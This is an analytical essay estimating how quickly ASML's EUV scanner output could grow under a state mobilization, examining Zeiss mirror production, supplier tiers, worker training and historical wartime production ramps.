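If Patel's forecast is too low, the world's stock of scanners at the end of 2030 will exceed it by less than the gap in growth rates suggests, because many of those machines will have been made in years on which he and ASML roughly agree. His forecast implies a stock of about 700. If ASML makes 110 machines in 2028 and its output then stays flat, the stock will be about 755, or 8% more. If output instead keeps growing by 30% a year through 2030, the stock will be about 865, or 24% more.

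ASML chose its 2025 target just after a boom and set it too high. Patel's ceiling for 2030 was probably too low, because he made his forecast before ASML had announced its largest increases.

Revenue has been just as hard to predict. At the same 2022 event, ASML forecast annual sales of €44–60 billion for 2030, and it now expects to reach the bottom of that range in 2026. Morningstar thinks sales could approach €70 billion in 2028. ASML has even raised its forecast for 2026 during the year, from €34–39 billion in January to €44–45 billion by October.

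These forecasts were wrong mainly about how much customers would buy, so they are weak evidence of how many machines ASML could build if a state guaranteed the orders and paid for the plant. Even if 100 machines is a sensible ceiling for a cautious company, it may be much too low under mobilization.

A wrong forecast can also reduce output. In 2025 ASML expected weaker demand for its most advanced DUV machines, so it had Zeiss, the German company that makes their optics, prepare for far fewer. Demand rose instead, and ASML was short of these machines in the first half of 2026. It expects to recover by the end of the year, but only enough to match the roughly 130 it shipped in 2025. An early purchase guarantee would have given Zeiss a reason to keep producing at the higher rate.

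## Which parts and suppliers set the pace?

ASML's halls have room to build about 110 low-NA scanners a year, but the company can finish only as many as it has parts for. It assembles each scanner from large modules, of which Patel names four: the light source, the stage that moves the mask, the stage that moves the wafer, and the optics. The optics come from Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor division of Germany's Zeiss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (2026), ASML wrote in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss SMT's capacity limits how many systems ASML can produce.

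### How Zeiss makes a mirror

The projection optics, which shrink the mask's pattern onto the wafer, contain six mirrors, according to the website Live in the Future. Patel thinks the whole scanner has about 18 mirrors, which would include the ones that shape the light before it reaches the mask. ASML's 65 scanners in 2026 need 390 projection mirrors, and 110 scanners would need 660.

Each mirror starts as a blank, a block of glassy material that hardly expands when it warms. *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner and colleagues, 2022) shows the main steps. Zeiss grinds the blank to roughly the right curve and polishes it, using robots. It then corrects the surface with a beam of ions (electrically charged atoms), which knocks material off spots that are still too high. Finally, it applies the reflective coating.

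Between these steps, Zeiss uses one instrument to check the overall shape of the mirror's surface, another to check its roughness, and a third to measure how much EUV light the finished coating reflects. After each measurement, Zeiss polishes the mirror again, repeating this until the errors are small enough. *High-NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Graeupner, 2021) gives a roughness of 42 picometres, about a fifth of the width of a silicon atom.

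Polishing a mirror too quickly is risky because polishing only removes material. If a spot ends up too low, Zeiss has to lower everything around it. A coating defect is worse because it comes after months of work on the mirror.

A standard mirror takes months to produce, according to Zeiss. The larger High-NA mirrors took more than a year each in 2020, said Peter Kürz, who runs Zeiss's High-NA business, in World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*. Zeiss works on many mirrors at once, so these times determine how much equipment it needs but don't directly limit output. If a standard mirror takes six months, Zeiss has about 195 projection mirrors in progress at today's rate. To supply 110 scanners a year, it would need enough polishing and measuring capacity for 330 at once.

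### The machines that measure the mirrors

Zeiss can only correct mirror errors that it can measure, and no existing instrument was accurate enough for High-NA, so Zeiss and ASML had to develop one alongside the optics. It is the most complex machine Zeiss has ever built, according to Zeiss' *High-NA-EUV lithography*. It measures mirrors inside a vacuum chamber five metres across and ten metres long, so that moving air and sound can't disturb the reading. The machine has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tonnes, nearly as much as a scanner. Equipping a High-NA mirror factory therefore requires first building a measuring machine on that scale.

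Standard low-NA mirrors are easier to measure. Kürz described vacuum measurement in 2020 as a step for the next generation of optics. Zeiss had delivered more than 180 sets of low-NA optics by June 2022, according to Bihr and colleagues, so it has a proven design for the equipment that measures them. It still has to build, install and calibrate more of that equipment before it can make many more mirrors.

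A made-up example shows how measurement can limit output. Suppose each mirror needs ten measurements, each measurement occupies an instrument for a day, and an instrument works 330 days a year. One instrument can then handle 33 mirrors a year, so 390 mirrors need 12 instruments. If Zeiss doubled its polishing robots but not its instruments, it would still finish only about 390 mirrors a year. To double output, it would also need 12 more instruments, or polishing accurate enough to get by with five measurements per mirror. Improving the polishing is cheaper and avoids the wait for new instruments, so in a mobilization some of the best engineers should work on it.

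High-NA machines took years to get from working mirror measurement to volume chip production. Graeupner reported in September 2021 that the mirror measurement was working, and by June 2022 the first mirrors met their final specification. ASML's customers began receiving machines in 2024 and using them in volume production in 2026. Much of that time went into making a new design work, so building copies of an existing design should be much faster.

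### The laser and the light source

Trumpf, a German laser maker, supplies the carbon dioxide laser that turns the tin droplets into plasma. Live in the Future quotes an assurance that Trumpf is "fully prepared to meet ASML's EUV demand over the next three years". That demand means growth of about 30% a year, so Trumpf may still be unprepared for growth of 100%.

Cymer, which ASML owns, builds the rest of the light source in San Diego, so ASML can decide how much to expand there, although Cymer has suppliers of its own. The source also keeps changing. ASML's first prototype produced one watt of EUV light in 2010. ASML says its latest commercial sources fire at 60,000 droplets a second, up from 50,000 in earlier ones. Suppliers have to learn to make new parts for each version. A state that wanted as many scanners as possible might freeze the design for a few years, although the machines would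 then be slower than if development had continued.

The light source also needs a collector, the curved mirror that gathers the EUV light, and Zeiss is the sole supplier of this part too. Collectors wear out, so they are needed for machines already in factories as well as for new ones. If a collector lasts 18 months, the 275 scanners in use at the start of 2026 need about 180 replacements a year, nearly three times the 65 needed for new scanners. Cleaning and recoating old collectors may cover much of this demand. But the demand for replacements grows with the number of scanners in use, even when ASML's output is flat.

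### The stages and the frames

Patel says the stage that carries the mask comes from Connecticut. The newsletter writer Winston says ASML has had a plant there, in Wilton, since 2001, when it bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American lithography maker. The wafer stage comes from Europe. Much of ASML's precision mechanical and electronic work goes to firms within 50 kilometres of its Veldhoven headquarters, including VDL, Neways, Sioux and Prodrive, according to Silicon Canals.

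VDL also makes the frames that hold the High-NA mirrors in place and sells them to Zeiss. According to VDL Groep's *VDL ETG builds complex frames for Zeiss*, each frame starts as two aluminium blocks weighing nearly 20 tonnes apiece. About 1,300 hours of machining reduces each block to 3 tonnes.

The 1,300 hours of milling for each frame take more than seven months at 40 hours a week, but less than eight weeks if the machine runs day and night. A mobilization can get this sort of gain quickly, provided that there are enough skilled operators for the extra shifts and that VDL isn't already running them.

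Once the existing milling machines are running nonstop, output grows much more slowly. To take on the Zeiss order, VDL had to build a new hall in Almelo, in the Netherlands, and convert an existing one into a cleanroom. It also had to raise a roof to fit equipment including a nine-metre-high measuring machine. The first frames came from its Swiss plant, which already had larger milling machines.

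### From assembly to the first production wafer

When the modules are ready, ASML assembles and tests the scanner, then takes it apart for shipping. Its engineers rebuild the machine at the chip factory and stay until it is fit for production.

| Stage | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Low-NA mirror | Zeiss SMT | Months |
| High-NA mirror | Zeiss SMT | More than a year (in 2020) |
| Frame for High-NA optics | VDL | About 1,300 machining hours for each of two blocks |
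| Assembly and testing | ASML | 22 weeks, falling to 15 or 16 |
| Dismantling, shipping and rebuilding | ASML | Several months |

The modules are built at the same time, so the slowest one determines when assembly can start. Suppose a set of standard mirrors takes six months, building them into finished optics takes two, ASML's own work takes four, and shipping and rebuilding take five. The scanner would then print its first production wafer 17 months after Zeiss started grinding the mirrors. Apart from ASML's four months, these figures are assumptions, but they fit with customers waiting more than a year for delivery.

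Even if Zeiss could double its mirror output starting tomorrow, chip factories would get no extra scanners for over a year. More money would do little to shorten the delay. Faster testing and larger installation teams could save some weeks at the end. A stock of finished mirrors would save more time, but Zeiss could build one only by making mirrors faster than ASML used them.

### Output equals that of the scarcest part

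A scanner with five of its six projection mirrors prints nothing. If suppliers can make $c_i$ units of part $i$ in a year and each scanner needs $n_i$ of them, yearly output is

$$Q = \min_i \frac{c_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose there are enough light sources for 120 scanners, enough stages for 100 and enough optics for 85. ASML can build only 85, even if the makers of light sources and stages double their plants. If Zeiss, which makes the optics, doubles its plant instead, output rises to 100, the limit set by the stages. A mobilization would keep running into new bottlenecks in this way, and money spent on other parts would not raise output until the scarcest one caught up.

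The scarce part can also be an ordinary one. If each of ASML's 5,000 or so suppliers had a 99.9% chance of delivering on time in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would is less than 1%. In normal times, stocks of spare parts absorb the delays. Rapid growth uses up those stocks just as suppliers are struggling with new staff and equipment. Stockpiling cheap parts early would be a sensible precaution.

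These suppliers form tiers. Zeiss is in tier one because it sells to ASML. VDL also sells to ASML directly, but it is in tier two when it makes frames for Zeiss. A firm that makes large castings or precision bearings for VDL would be in tier three. Zeiss alone has a network of around 1,200 companies. Makers of factory equipment can also delay production. If VDL needs a larger milling machine and delivery takes a year, its frames are late, Zeiss's optics are late as a result, and ASML can't finish its scanners. A list of the scanner's parts would not show this problem, because the milling machine isn't one of them.

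### Expanding three tiers

Suppose tier one needs 6 months to expand, tier two 12, and tier three 18. In the worst case, each tier starts expanding only after the one above it has finished. Tier one expands, finds that it can't get enough parts, and places larger orders with tier two. Tier two then expands and has the same trouble with tier three. The whole chain is ready after 6 + 12 + 18 = 36 months.

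If a central planner orders all three tiers to start on the same day, the chain is ready in 18 months, the time the slowest tier needs. That is half the time it would take without coordination, even though no tier works faster.

| How the tiers expand | Time until all are ready |
|---|---|
| One after another | 36 months |
| All at once | 18 months |
| All at once, but tier two needs equipment from tier three's new plant | 26 months |

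Coordination helps less in the last row, because tier two has to wait for measuring machines from tier three's new plant. Suppose tier two spends 4 of its 12 months constructing a building and 8 installing and calibrating the machines, which arrive only in month 18. It can put up the building while it waits, but it still needs 8 months after the machines arrive, so the chain is ready in month 26.

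Coordination also changes where extra effort helps. When the tiers expand one after another, cutting three months from any tier finishes the expansion three months sooner. When they all start together, only tier three's time affects the finish date. Reducing it from 18 months to 12 would save six months, but halving tier one's time would save nothing. Tier one could start a year later than the others and still be ready on time.

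In practice, firms share forecasts and order ahead, as ASML is doing for 2028, so the delay without a planner would be less than 36 months. But ASML has the most contact with its tier-one suppliers, so a state would probably gain most by reaching the smaller firms further down the supply chain.

New capacity also takes time to produce working scanners. If all three tiers started in January 2027, they would be ready in July 2028. If the new capacity included mirrors, the first extra scanners would start printing production wafers about 17 months later, near the end of 2029. Before then, any increase would have to come from spare capacity, longer shifts and the expansions already under way.

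### Why suppliers hold back

Zeiss SMT appears to get nearly nine tenths of its revenue from ASML. ASML bought €4.41 billion worth of goods from it and its subsidiaries in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, while Zeiss SMT's revenue was €5.06 billion in the fiscal year ending that September, a slightly different period. If ASML's orders fell, Zeiss couldn't sell its EUV mirrors to anyone else.

The same is true of much of its equipment. Zeiss spent about €150 million on buildings and infrastructure for an earlier lithography factory in Oberkochen, and more than €300 million on production and measuring equipment, according to Evertiq's *Carl Zeiss SMT opens new facility*. A company can let or sell an empty hall, but it would struggle to find a buyer for a 150-tonne instrument that measures EUV mirrors.

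Past busts make suppliers more cautious still. An invented case shows why they might turn down an expansion that is likely to make money. A supplier considers a plant that costs €300 million and earns €60 million a year. If the boom lasts ten years, the plant earns €600 million, for a profit of €300 million. If orders stop after two years, it earns only €120 million, for a loss of €180 million. With a 70% chance that the boom lasts, the expected profit is €156 million:

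$$0.7 \times 300 - 0.3 \times 180 = 156$$

A large company with many such projects would build the plant, but a family firm might reasonably refuse, or build half as much, if a €180 million loss would bankrupt it.

A purchase guarantee removes that risk. If the state promises to cover the supplier's loss, the expected cost to the public is 30% of €180 million, or €54 million, which is well under the price of one scanner. If the boom lasts, the guarantee costs nothing. The guarantee would have to be limited to parts that meet the specification, because otherwise the state would be rewarding suppliers for building plants that don't work.

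ASML already does something similar for Zeiss. At the end of 2025 it had lent Zeiss SMT €1.91 billion and paid it a further €1.19 billion in advance for optics. The loans for new plant are interest-free and run for seven or 15 years. Repayments vary with Zeiss SMT's revenue, so ASML carries part of the risk if business is bad. ASML once relied on its own customers in this way. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of the company for €3.85 billion and put another €1.38 billion into its research, Winston writes.

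Because of the arrangement with Zeiss, a public guarantee would probably change less at Zeiss than at smaller suppliers. It would most help a tier-two or tier-three firm that needs special equipment for EUV and has no rich customer to pay for it. Even then, the guarantee would mainly lead the firm to decide to build sooner, and the firm would still have to wait for its equipment.

### How fast could Zeiss expand?

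Patel's forecast for scanner output is low partly because of the optics. He calls mirror-making "artisanal", because Zeiss makes only hundreds of mirrors a year, or perhaps about a thousand, and the work needs rare skills. He also said in March 2026 that Zeiss had not tried to expand its capacity, because it didn't foresee how many scanners AI would need.

In the summer of 2026 a Zeiss executive was more optimistic, telling Bloomberg that the company had enlarged its Oberkochen site, was building more capacity elsewhere and could scale further if needed (van Gerven, 2026, *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns*). Van Gerven points out that Zeiss has held up EUV production twice before, when chipmakers first adopted EUV and during the pandemic boom.

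Zeiss broke ground at Oberkochen in May 2022 and is adding about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. It calls this the biggest ramp-up in the division's history. Patel was therefore wrong when he said, almost four years after the groundbreaking, that Zeiss had not tried to expand. His guess that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss worked on EUV optics was also too low. Kürz said in 2020 that more than 1,000 people were making and measuring the mirrors, and around 2,000 of the division's 9,349 employees now work on High-NA alone.

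But Patel's main point was about speed, and the executive gave no figure for how far or how fast Zeiss could expand. Zeiss's building projects have been slow. The first new building at Oberkochen, which Zeiss (2026) describes as an office building, opened in July 2026, more than four years after groundbreaking. More buildings will follow in stages. At Wetzlar, where Zeiss makes optics for DUV machines, it broke ground on another factory in spring 2023 and finished the shell in June 2024 (Zeiss, 2024), but the factory was still under construction two years later.

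Fitting out a factory seems to take longer than putting up the walls. Zeiss's Wetzlar factory will have 12,000 square metres of production space for about 150 employees, or 80 square metres each, so most of the space is presumably for machines. Zeiss may also have worked slowly on purpose, since demand for scanners was weak for part of this period. Four years is therefore a poor estimate for an emergency programme, which could build around the clock and fit out existing cleanrooms while it waited for new ones.

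Some of the new space will go to High-NA optics, which have about seven times the volume and weight of low-NA ones, so even a few sets take up a lot of room. A state that cared only about the number of scanners could pause High-NA and move the staff and floor space to low-NA mirrors. That would slow the chip industry's progress somewhat, and the large High-NA instruments might not suit the smaller mirrors.

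ASML's study of producing 110 machines in 2028 is better evidence than either of these general statements, because ASML is unlikely to have considered that number without checking that Zeiss could probably supply the optics. The number implies that Zeiss can raise its output of low-NA optics by about 70% in two years, helped by a construction programme that began in 2022.

Growth beyond that would need more measuring instruments and more finished factory space, and Zeiss can't get either quickly. If a government wanted 200 scanners a year by 2030, it would be wise to order the instruments in 2027, before it knew whether the rest of the supply chain could keep up. Some might sit idle, but the instruments would cost little compared with the value of the scanners they made possible.

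## How quickly could enough skilled people be trained?

New mirror factories and assembly halls would need four groups of workers who are especially scarce. Zeiss needs specialists to polish and coat its mirrors, and metrologists, who measure each surface to find where it is still wrong. ASML needs system integrators, who join the modules together and find the fault when every part has passed its own test but the machine still doesn't work. It also needs test and field engineers to check each scanner, rebuild it at the customer's factory and keep it running.

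### How many specialists are there?

Patel's guess that fewer than a thousand people work on EUV optics at Zeiss was too low. Kürz put the number of mirror workers at over 1,000 in 2020, and ASML's EUV output has more than doubled since then, so the number today is probably well above 1,000. No published figure covers exactly the people who work on EUV optics at Zeiss. ZEISS's *Working where tomorrow starts* lists 9,349 people in the semiconductor division, but the division also makes DUV optics and equipment for masks. The more than 3,300 jobs that ZEISS (2020) credits to EUV include those at Trumpf.

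Patel may still be right about the people who matter most for training. An operator who loads mirrors into a polishing robot can't necessarily teach a newcomer how to fix a mirror that keeps failing inspection. If Zeiss has 1,500 mirror workers and one in five could teach the hardest parts of the job, it has only 300 teachers for those parts.

Zeiss has few apprentices. Its *Annual Report 2024/25* lists 834 trainees and dual-degree students in the entire group, which employs 46,622 people. A German apprenticeship in precision optics lasts three and a half years, so someone who starts in September 2027 qualifies in early 2031. The company also names tight labour markets and the retirement of the baby boomers as risks. In an emergency, it could ask retired polishers to return as instructors.

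ASML has shown that it can hire quickly. The table sets its headcount, from Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding Employees* (2025), beside its EUV sales.

| Year | Employees at year end | Growth | EUV machines sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26,614 | 15% | 31 |
| 2021 | 29,861 | 12% | 42 |
| 2022 | 36,112 | 21% | 40 |
| 2023 | 40,309 | 12% | 53 |
| 2024 | 42,786 | 6% | 44 |

ASML added only 734 people in 2025 and ended the year with 43,520, according to Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding Employees* (2026). These totals include researchers, office staff and people who build DUV machines, so they overstate the number who can assemble an EUV scanner.

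Earlier hiring helps to explain why ASML can expand so fast now. At least 39% of its staff at the end of 2025 had joined in the previous five years, many of them during the hiring rush of 2021 to 2023. By the time orders surged in 2026, most of those recruits had more than two years' experience. ASML is using up this reserve of trained people and its spare floor space, so it can't rely on them for a later expansion.

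ASML even has a surplus of some staff. In January 2026 it announced a net cut of about 1,700 positions in its technology and IT departments (ASML, 2025). Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026) reported that manufacturing and customer support would keep growing. In a mobilization, ASML could retain some of the affected staff as instructors, since many presumably know the machines well.

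Field engineers are probably the easiest group to expand. ASML has more than 6,000 customer support engineers for over 4,000 machines of all types (ASML, *Become a customer support engineer*). Engineers need three to six months of training for simple maintenance and longer for complex repairs (Reuters, *ASML Launches Engineering Academy in Phoenix*, 2025). The Phoenix academy can train over 1,000 engineers a year, and ASML expects to raise that to 2,000, though some places go to chipmakers' own staff. It is ASML's only American site that can teach all its product lines (Arizona Commerce Authority, 2025). ASML likes to recruit people who maintained fighter jets for the US Navy or Air Force because they are used to servicing complicated machines.

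If each scanner needs the same number of field engineers, Patel's 700 scanners at the end of 2030 would need about two and a half times as many engineers as the 275 at the start of 2026. The workforce would have to grow about 20% a year, which looks feasible with training this short. One obstacle is that trainees need machines to practise on, and customers want every scanner ASML can make, so the academy's students often work on old prototypes.

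### What people can't learn from documents

Polishers, metrologists and system integrators take longer to train because much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone who already has it. ASML plans its training on the assumption that employees learn 70% on the job, 20% from coaching and 10% from courses. ASML told reporters in January 2026 that its Eindhoven academy receives about 400 employees a day and 26,500 a year, which implies an average visit of less than four days, assuming 250 working days a year.

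In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how such knowledge spreads. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new kind of carbon dioxide laser, and several British laboratories were trying to copy it. Collins found that no laboratory succeeded using published articles alone. Every group that built a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one, and some groups failed even with that contact. Talking to a go-between who understood the theory but had never built the laser was not enough.

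One difficulty was that the wire from a capacitor to an electrode had to be short. Successful builders kept it short by mounting their heavy capacitors in an awkward position. At first even people with working lasers didn't realize that the length mattered, so they had no reason to mention it in a paper. A newcomer who copied the circuit diagram correctly could still end up with a laser that didn't work.

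Collins found a similar problem with measurement in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Physicists wanted to know how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, because they were considering sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. A Moscow group had published remarkably long times, which no Western laboratory could match for about 20 years. A Glasgow group finally matched them after working side by side with one of the Russians. They learned, among other things, how to grease the thread that held the crystal and how long to keep trying before giving up on a measurement.

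In both cases, a handful of researchers were building or measuring something new to them. A factory's staff repeat the same job hundreds of times a year, so they have more chances to notice what matters and write it down. Once people knew about the short wire, they could explain it in one sentence. Collins suggested that scientists could make their experiments easier to repeat by adding a little more information to their reports, such as how difficult the work had been. Zeiss could similarly record its best metrologists as they work and ask them to explain each decision.

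That would shorten the training, but trainees would still need a teacher. ASML's staff surveys suggest there is room for improvement. Employees wanted teams to share knowledge better, and the few new recruits who were unhappy with their start mostly wanted more training and better-organized information.

### How training affects output

Experts who teach have less time for production, so a training programme lowers output before it raises it. In a simple model, a factory has 100 experts who together produce 100 units a year. Each can train one newcomer at a time, which takes two years and cuts the expert's output by a third during that time. Trainees produce nothing until they finish, and then produce as much as any other expert.

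| Policy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Everyone teaches for two years, then stops | 67 | 67 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 733 |
| Everyone teaches for four years, then stops | 67 | 67 | 133 | 133 | 400 | 800 |
| Everyone teaches throughout | 67 | 67 | 133 | 133 | 267 | 667 |

If everyone teaches throughout, the factory needs four years to catch up with the total it would have produced without any training. But by the end of year five, it has 400 experts and another 400 people halfway through their training. A government that expected to need scanners for a decade would choose this policy, while one that wanted as many as possible within three years would stop training after the first round.

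In general, if a share $f$ of the experts is always teaching and training takes $T$ years, the number of experts grows each year by a factor of

$$m = (1+f)^{1/T}$$

If every expert taught and training took two years, the number of experts would grow 1.41x a year. Growing 1.3x a year, the rate ASML plans for 2027, would require 69% of the experts to be teaching at any time, which would cut current output by 23%. If the same cut applied to whole scanners, ASML would make 65 machines in 2027 instead of the planned 85, no more than in 2026.

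In practice the dip would be smaller, because trainees do useful work long before they are experts. If they averaged a third of an expert's output over the two years, they would make up for their teachers' lost time. Experts could also work longer hours. One who loses a third of a 40-hour week to teaching could restore their output by working 53 hours. That is within ASML's normal cap of 60 hours a week including overtime, but Dutch law limits the average to 48 over any 16 weeks, so the state would have to relax the rules. Two years of 53-hour weeks might also drive some of the best people to leave.

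Growth depends heavily on how long training takes. If it took one year instead of two, the number of experts could double every year. It could also double every year if training still took two years but each expert could teach three people at once, perhaps with the help of simulators or AI. If half of the trainees left on finishing, growth would drop from 1.41x to 1.22x a year. ASML's 2025 staff turnover of 4.1% would reduce it only to about 1.36x.

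Even in the model, which leaves out shortages of recruits, practice equipment and parts, one-to-one training over two years appears too slow to keep doubling output every year. To sustain that growth, a mobilization would have to change how people learn the work or reduce the amount of work that needs experts.

### Dividing skilled jobs into simple ones

Both world wars forced factories to split skilled jobs into simpler ones. In Britain during the First World War, engineering firms ran out of craftsmen who had served apprenticeships of five years or more, so they adopted the "dilution" of labour. Where a craftsman might previously have set up a lathe, made a part from start to finish and checked it, he now set up machines for several newcomers, each of whom learned one operation. The unions agreed to suspend their rules on who could do skilled work, on the understanding that the rules would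 return after the war. By 1918 around 950,000 women worked in munitions, most of them without an engineering apprenticeship.

The United States took a more systematic approach in the Second World War. In 1940 the government set up Training Within Industry (TWI), which taught factory supervisors how to instruct others. One of its first problems was a shortage of people to grind lenses for military instruments such as periscopes and bombsights. A master lens grinder took about five years to train. According to its founders, TWI divided the craft into separate jobs, found that most of them didn't need a master, and cut the training for those to a few months.

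TWI then developed ten-hour courses for supervisors. The best known, Job Instruction, taught them to break a task into steps, explain the reason for each one, and have the learner perform the task while explaining it back. This last part helps bring out tacit knowledge by exposing what the instructor forgot to mention. By 1945 about 1.7 million people in more than 16,000 plants had completed a course. In TWI's final survey, 86% of plants reported that production had risen by at least a quarter, and all of them reported cutting training time by at least as much.

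Those results probably overstate the programme's effect. The plants assessed themselves, and many were also getting new machinery and far larger orders, which would have raised their output anyway. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (2022), by Nicola Bianchi and Michela Giorcelli, provides better evidence. It traces all 11,575 firms that applied for TWI training and, because not all of them received it, compares similar firms with and without the training. The trained firms' performance improved, and the gains lasted for years after the war.

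If jobs are split up so that newcomers do a share $s$ of an expert's work, the same number of experts can support $1/(1-s)$ times as much output. Output can double if newcomers take over half the work, and grow fivefold if they take over 80%. The gain is one-time, but it could come within months, while new experts are still being trained.

Zeiss has probably already made much of this gain. Robots do the polishing and ion beams make the final corrections, so little handwork is left to divide up. Newcomers could still clean mirrors, load machines and run routine measurements, leaving the experts to interpret the results. Mistakes are also harder to recover from than they were in 1940. A factory then could throw away a bad lens and grind another, but a botched coating on an EUV mirror spoils months of work. Newcomers should therefore start with the early grinding, when there is plenty of material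 left to correct an error.

Assembly at ASML looks easier to divide. If one team installed the same module in one scanner after another, a newcomer could practise the task dozens of times a year. Experienced integrators would still have to find faults in the finished machine. The company would also have to win over its staff, as the British government did in 1915, because its works councils often have a say in reorganizations.

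### American submarines

The US Navy's submarine programme shows how slowly output can respond even when a government treats it as a priority. The Navy has ordered Virginia-class attack submarines at about two a year since 2011, but the two shipyards responsible have built only 1.1 to 1.2 a year since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Navy wants to reach two a year by 2028 and then 2.33, to replace the submarines it has promised to sell to Australia.

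Federal spending has not closed the gap. The Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, calculated in 2025 that the Navy and the Defense Department had spent more than $5.8 billion on shipbuilding capacity from 2014 to 2023, much of it for submarines, and planned to spend another $12.6 billion by 2028. It also found that they had not fully determined whether the spending was effective.

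Officials blame a shortage of skilled workers and of parts from suppliers. Many experienced workers and suppliers left the business because the United States ordered very few submarines in the 1990s, and those workers were not there to train the next generation. The Navy estimates that the industry has to hire more than 100,000 people over a decade, but Navy officials told Congress in 2025 that more than half of new workers in the critical trades were leaving within their first year. In the training model, this means that experienced workers keep losing working time to teaching, while few of their trainees stay long enough to become experts.

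ASML is in a much better position than the submarine yards because it pays well, loses few people and has never stopped making EUV scanners. The yards also took on a second, larger class of submarine while trying to speed up the first, so the number of boats understates how much their work has grown. Small suppliers further down ASML's chain are more like the yards. A machine shop that makes frames or vacuum parts competes for welders and machinists with every other local employer, and if a government paid only for new equipment, the shop might have nobody to operate it. Some of the money would do more good as higher wages for people who stay at least two years.

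### Project Beethoven

The Dutch state is already trying to provide ASML with more skilled people. In March 2024, after the company hinted that it might expand abroad, the government announced Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion package funded jointly with the Eindhoven region. It pays for transport, housing, the power grid and technical education. The education money, €450 million through 2030 and €80 million a year after that, is meant to train tens of thousands more technicians and engineers for the chip industry.

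Housing may matter as much as the courses, because recruits need somewhere to live near Eindhoven to learn from the people who work there. ASML acknowledges that its growth has put pressure on affordable housing around its headquarters in Veldhoven, and it is investing in homes there.

The package is better suited to ASML's long-term growth than to an emergency. A Dutch vocational course can take four years, and a bachelor's and master's degree in engineering together normally take five. A student who starts university in September 2027 would graduate in 2032 and, after two years of working beside an expert, be fully productive in 2034.

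A mobilization that began in 2027 would have to rely on people who already had most of the skills. Aircraft technicians could become field engineers, and ASML's DUV staff could learn to assemble EUV machines, though this would reduce DUV output somewhat. Zeiss could hire makers of large telescope mirrors, some of whom correct mirror surfaces with ion beams, as Zeiss does. If they started training while Zeiss was waiting for new instruments, many could be ready by the time the instruments were. Until then, they would have to train on Zeiss's existing instruments, which it also needs for current mirror production.

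## How fast did production grow in past mobilizations?

Past mobilizations also ran short of skilled people, parts and floor space, yet some of them multiplied the output of complicated products within a few years. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly industry could build robots after a sudden jump in demand, using six cases in which a war caused such a jump. For each product, it compares the annual production multiplier before the shock with the one after it. The last column divides the later multiplier by the earlier one.

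| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1x | 4.65x | about 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1x | 1.7x | about 1.7 |

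Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Fighters, tanks and shells fall within that range. Synthetic rubber is far above it because the industry started from almost nothing, and even so it took four years to build. The drones are below it, although their makers went from small workshops to building more than two million a year.

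Epoch's factor applies to the growth rate, so the result for EUV scanners depends on how fast output was growing beforehand. ASML's EUV sales grew by only about 3% a year from 2021 to 2025. Multiplying 1.03x by the factor gives roughly 1.4x to 2.3x a year. Starting from ASML's planned 1.3x instead gives 1.8x to 2.9x, and at 2.9x ASML would go from 65 scanners a year to more than 12,000 in five years, which is absurd. The lower range makes more sense because the planned 1.3x is already a response to a demand shock. ASML's 2026 growth in low-NA machines, 1.48x, falls inside that range.

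The baselines in the table aren't consistent either. American tank output was already growing 2.57x a year before the shock, presumably because rearmament had begun. Following one industry like ASML's year by year is more useful, and the closest match is American machine tools.

### American machine tools, 1938 to 1945

Machine tools are lathes, grinders, presses and other powered machines that shape metal. In the Second World War, a factory needed them before it could make engines or guns, much as a chip factory needs scanners. Machine tools and scanners are also made in similar ways. *Productivity in Machine Tool Industry* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1981) reports that firms build machine tools in small batches with a lot of labour, even though their customers may use them for mass production.

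TIME reported that the American machine-tool industry in 1940 consisted of some 800 small family firms, which together produced $100 million to $150 million worth of machines in a normal year. It was the first industry people in Washington called a bottleneck when they began to discuss rearmament. By then, large numbers of orders were arriving from Europe. TIME put exports in 1940 at close to half of output, compared with the usual 20–25%.

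The table gives yearly output. The 1939 figure comes from TIME's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, the 1940 and 1941 figures from TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, and the 1942 figure from the Senate Select Committee on Small Business's *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952).

| Year | Output | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | $200 million | – |
| 1940 | $450 million | 2.25x |
| 1941 | $775 million | 1.7x |
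| 1942 | $1,540 million | 2.0x |

Output grew 7.7-fold in three years, or almost 2x a year. Some of that growth came from higher prices, but the number of machines built grew nearly as fast. Warner & Swasey, a lathe maker in Cleveland, built 80 machines a month in 1939, 300 in mid-1941 and 750 in mid-1943, an average growth of about 1.75x a year.

Officials sometimes claimed larger increases. In December 1942 the War Production Board, which directed the American war economy, announced that machine tool output was 15 times that of 1939, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942). The Board also said that makers had over $1 billion of unfilled orders, enough for nine months of work. That implies output of a little over $110 million a month, about seven times the 1939 average. The figure of 15 fits only if the Board was comparing 1942 with an ordinary prewar year, when output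 was about $100 million.

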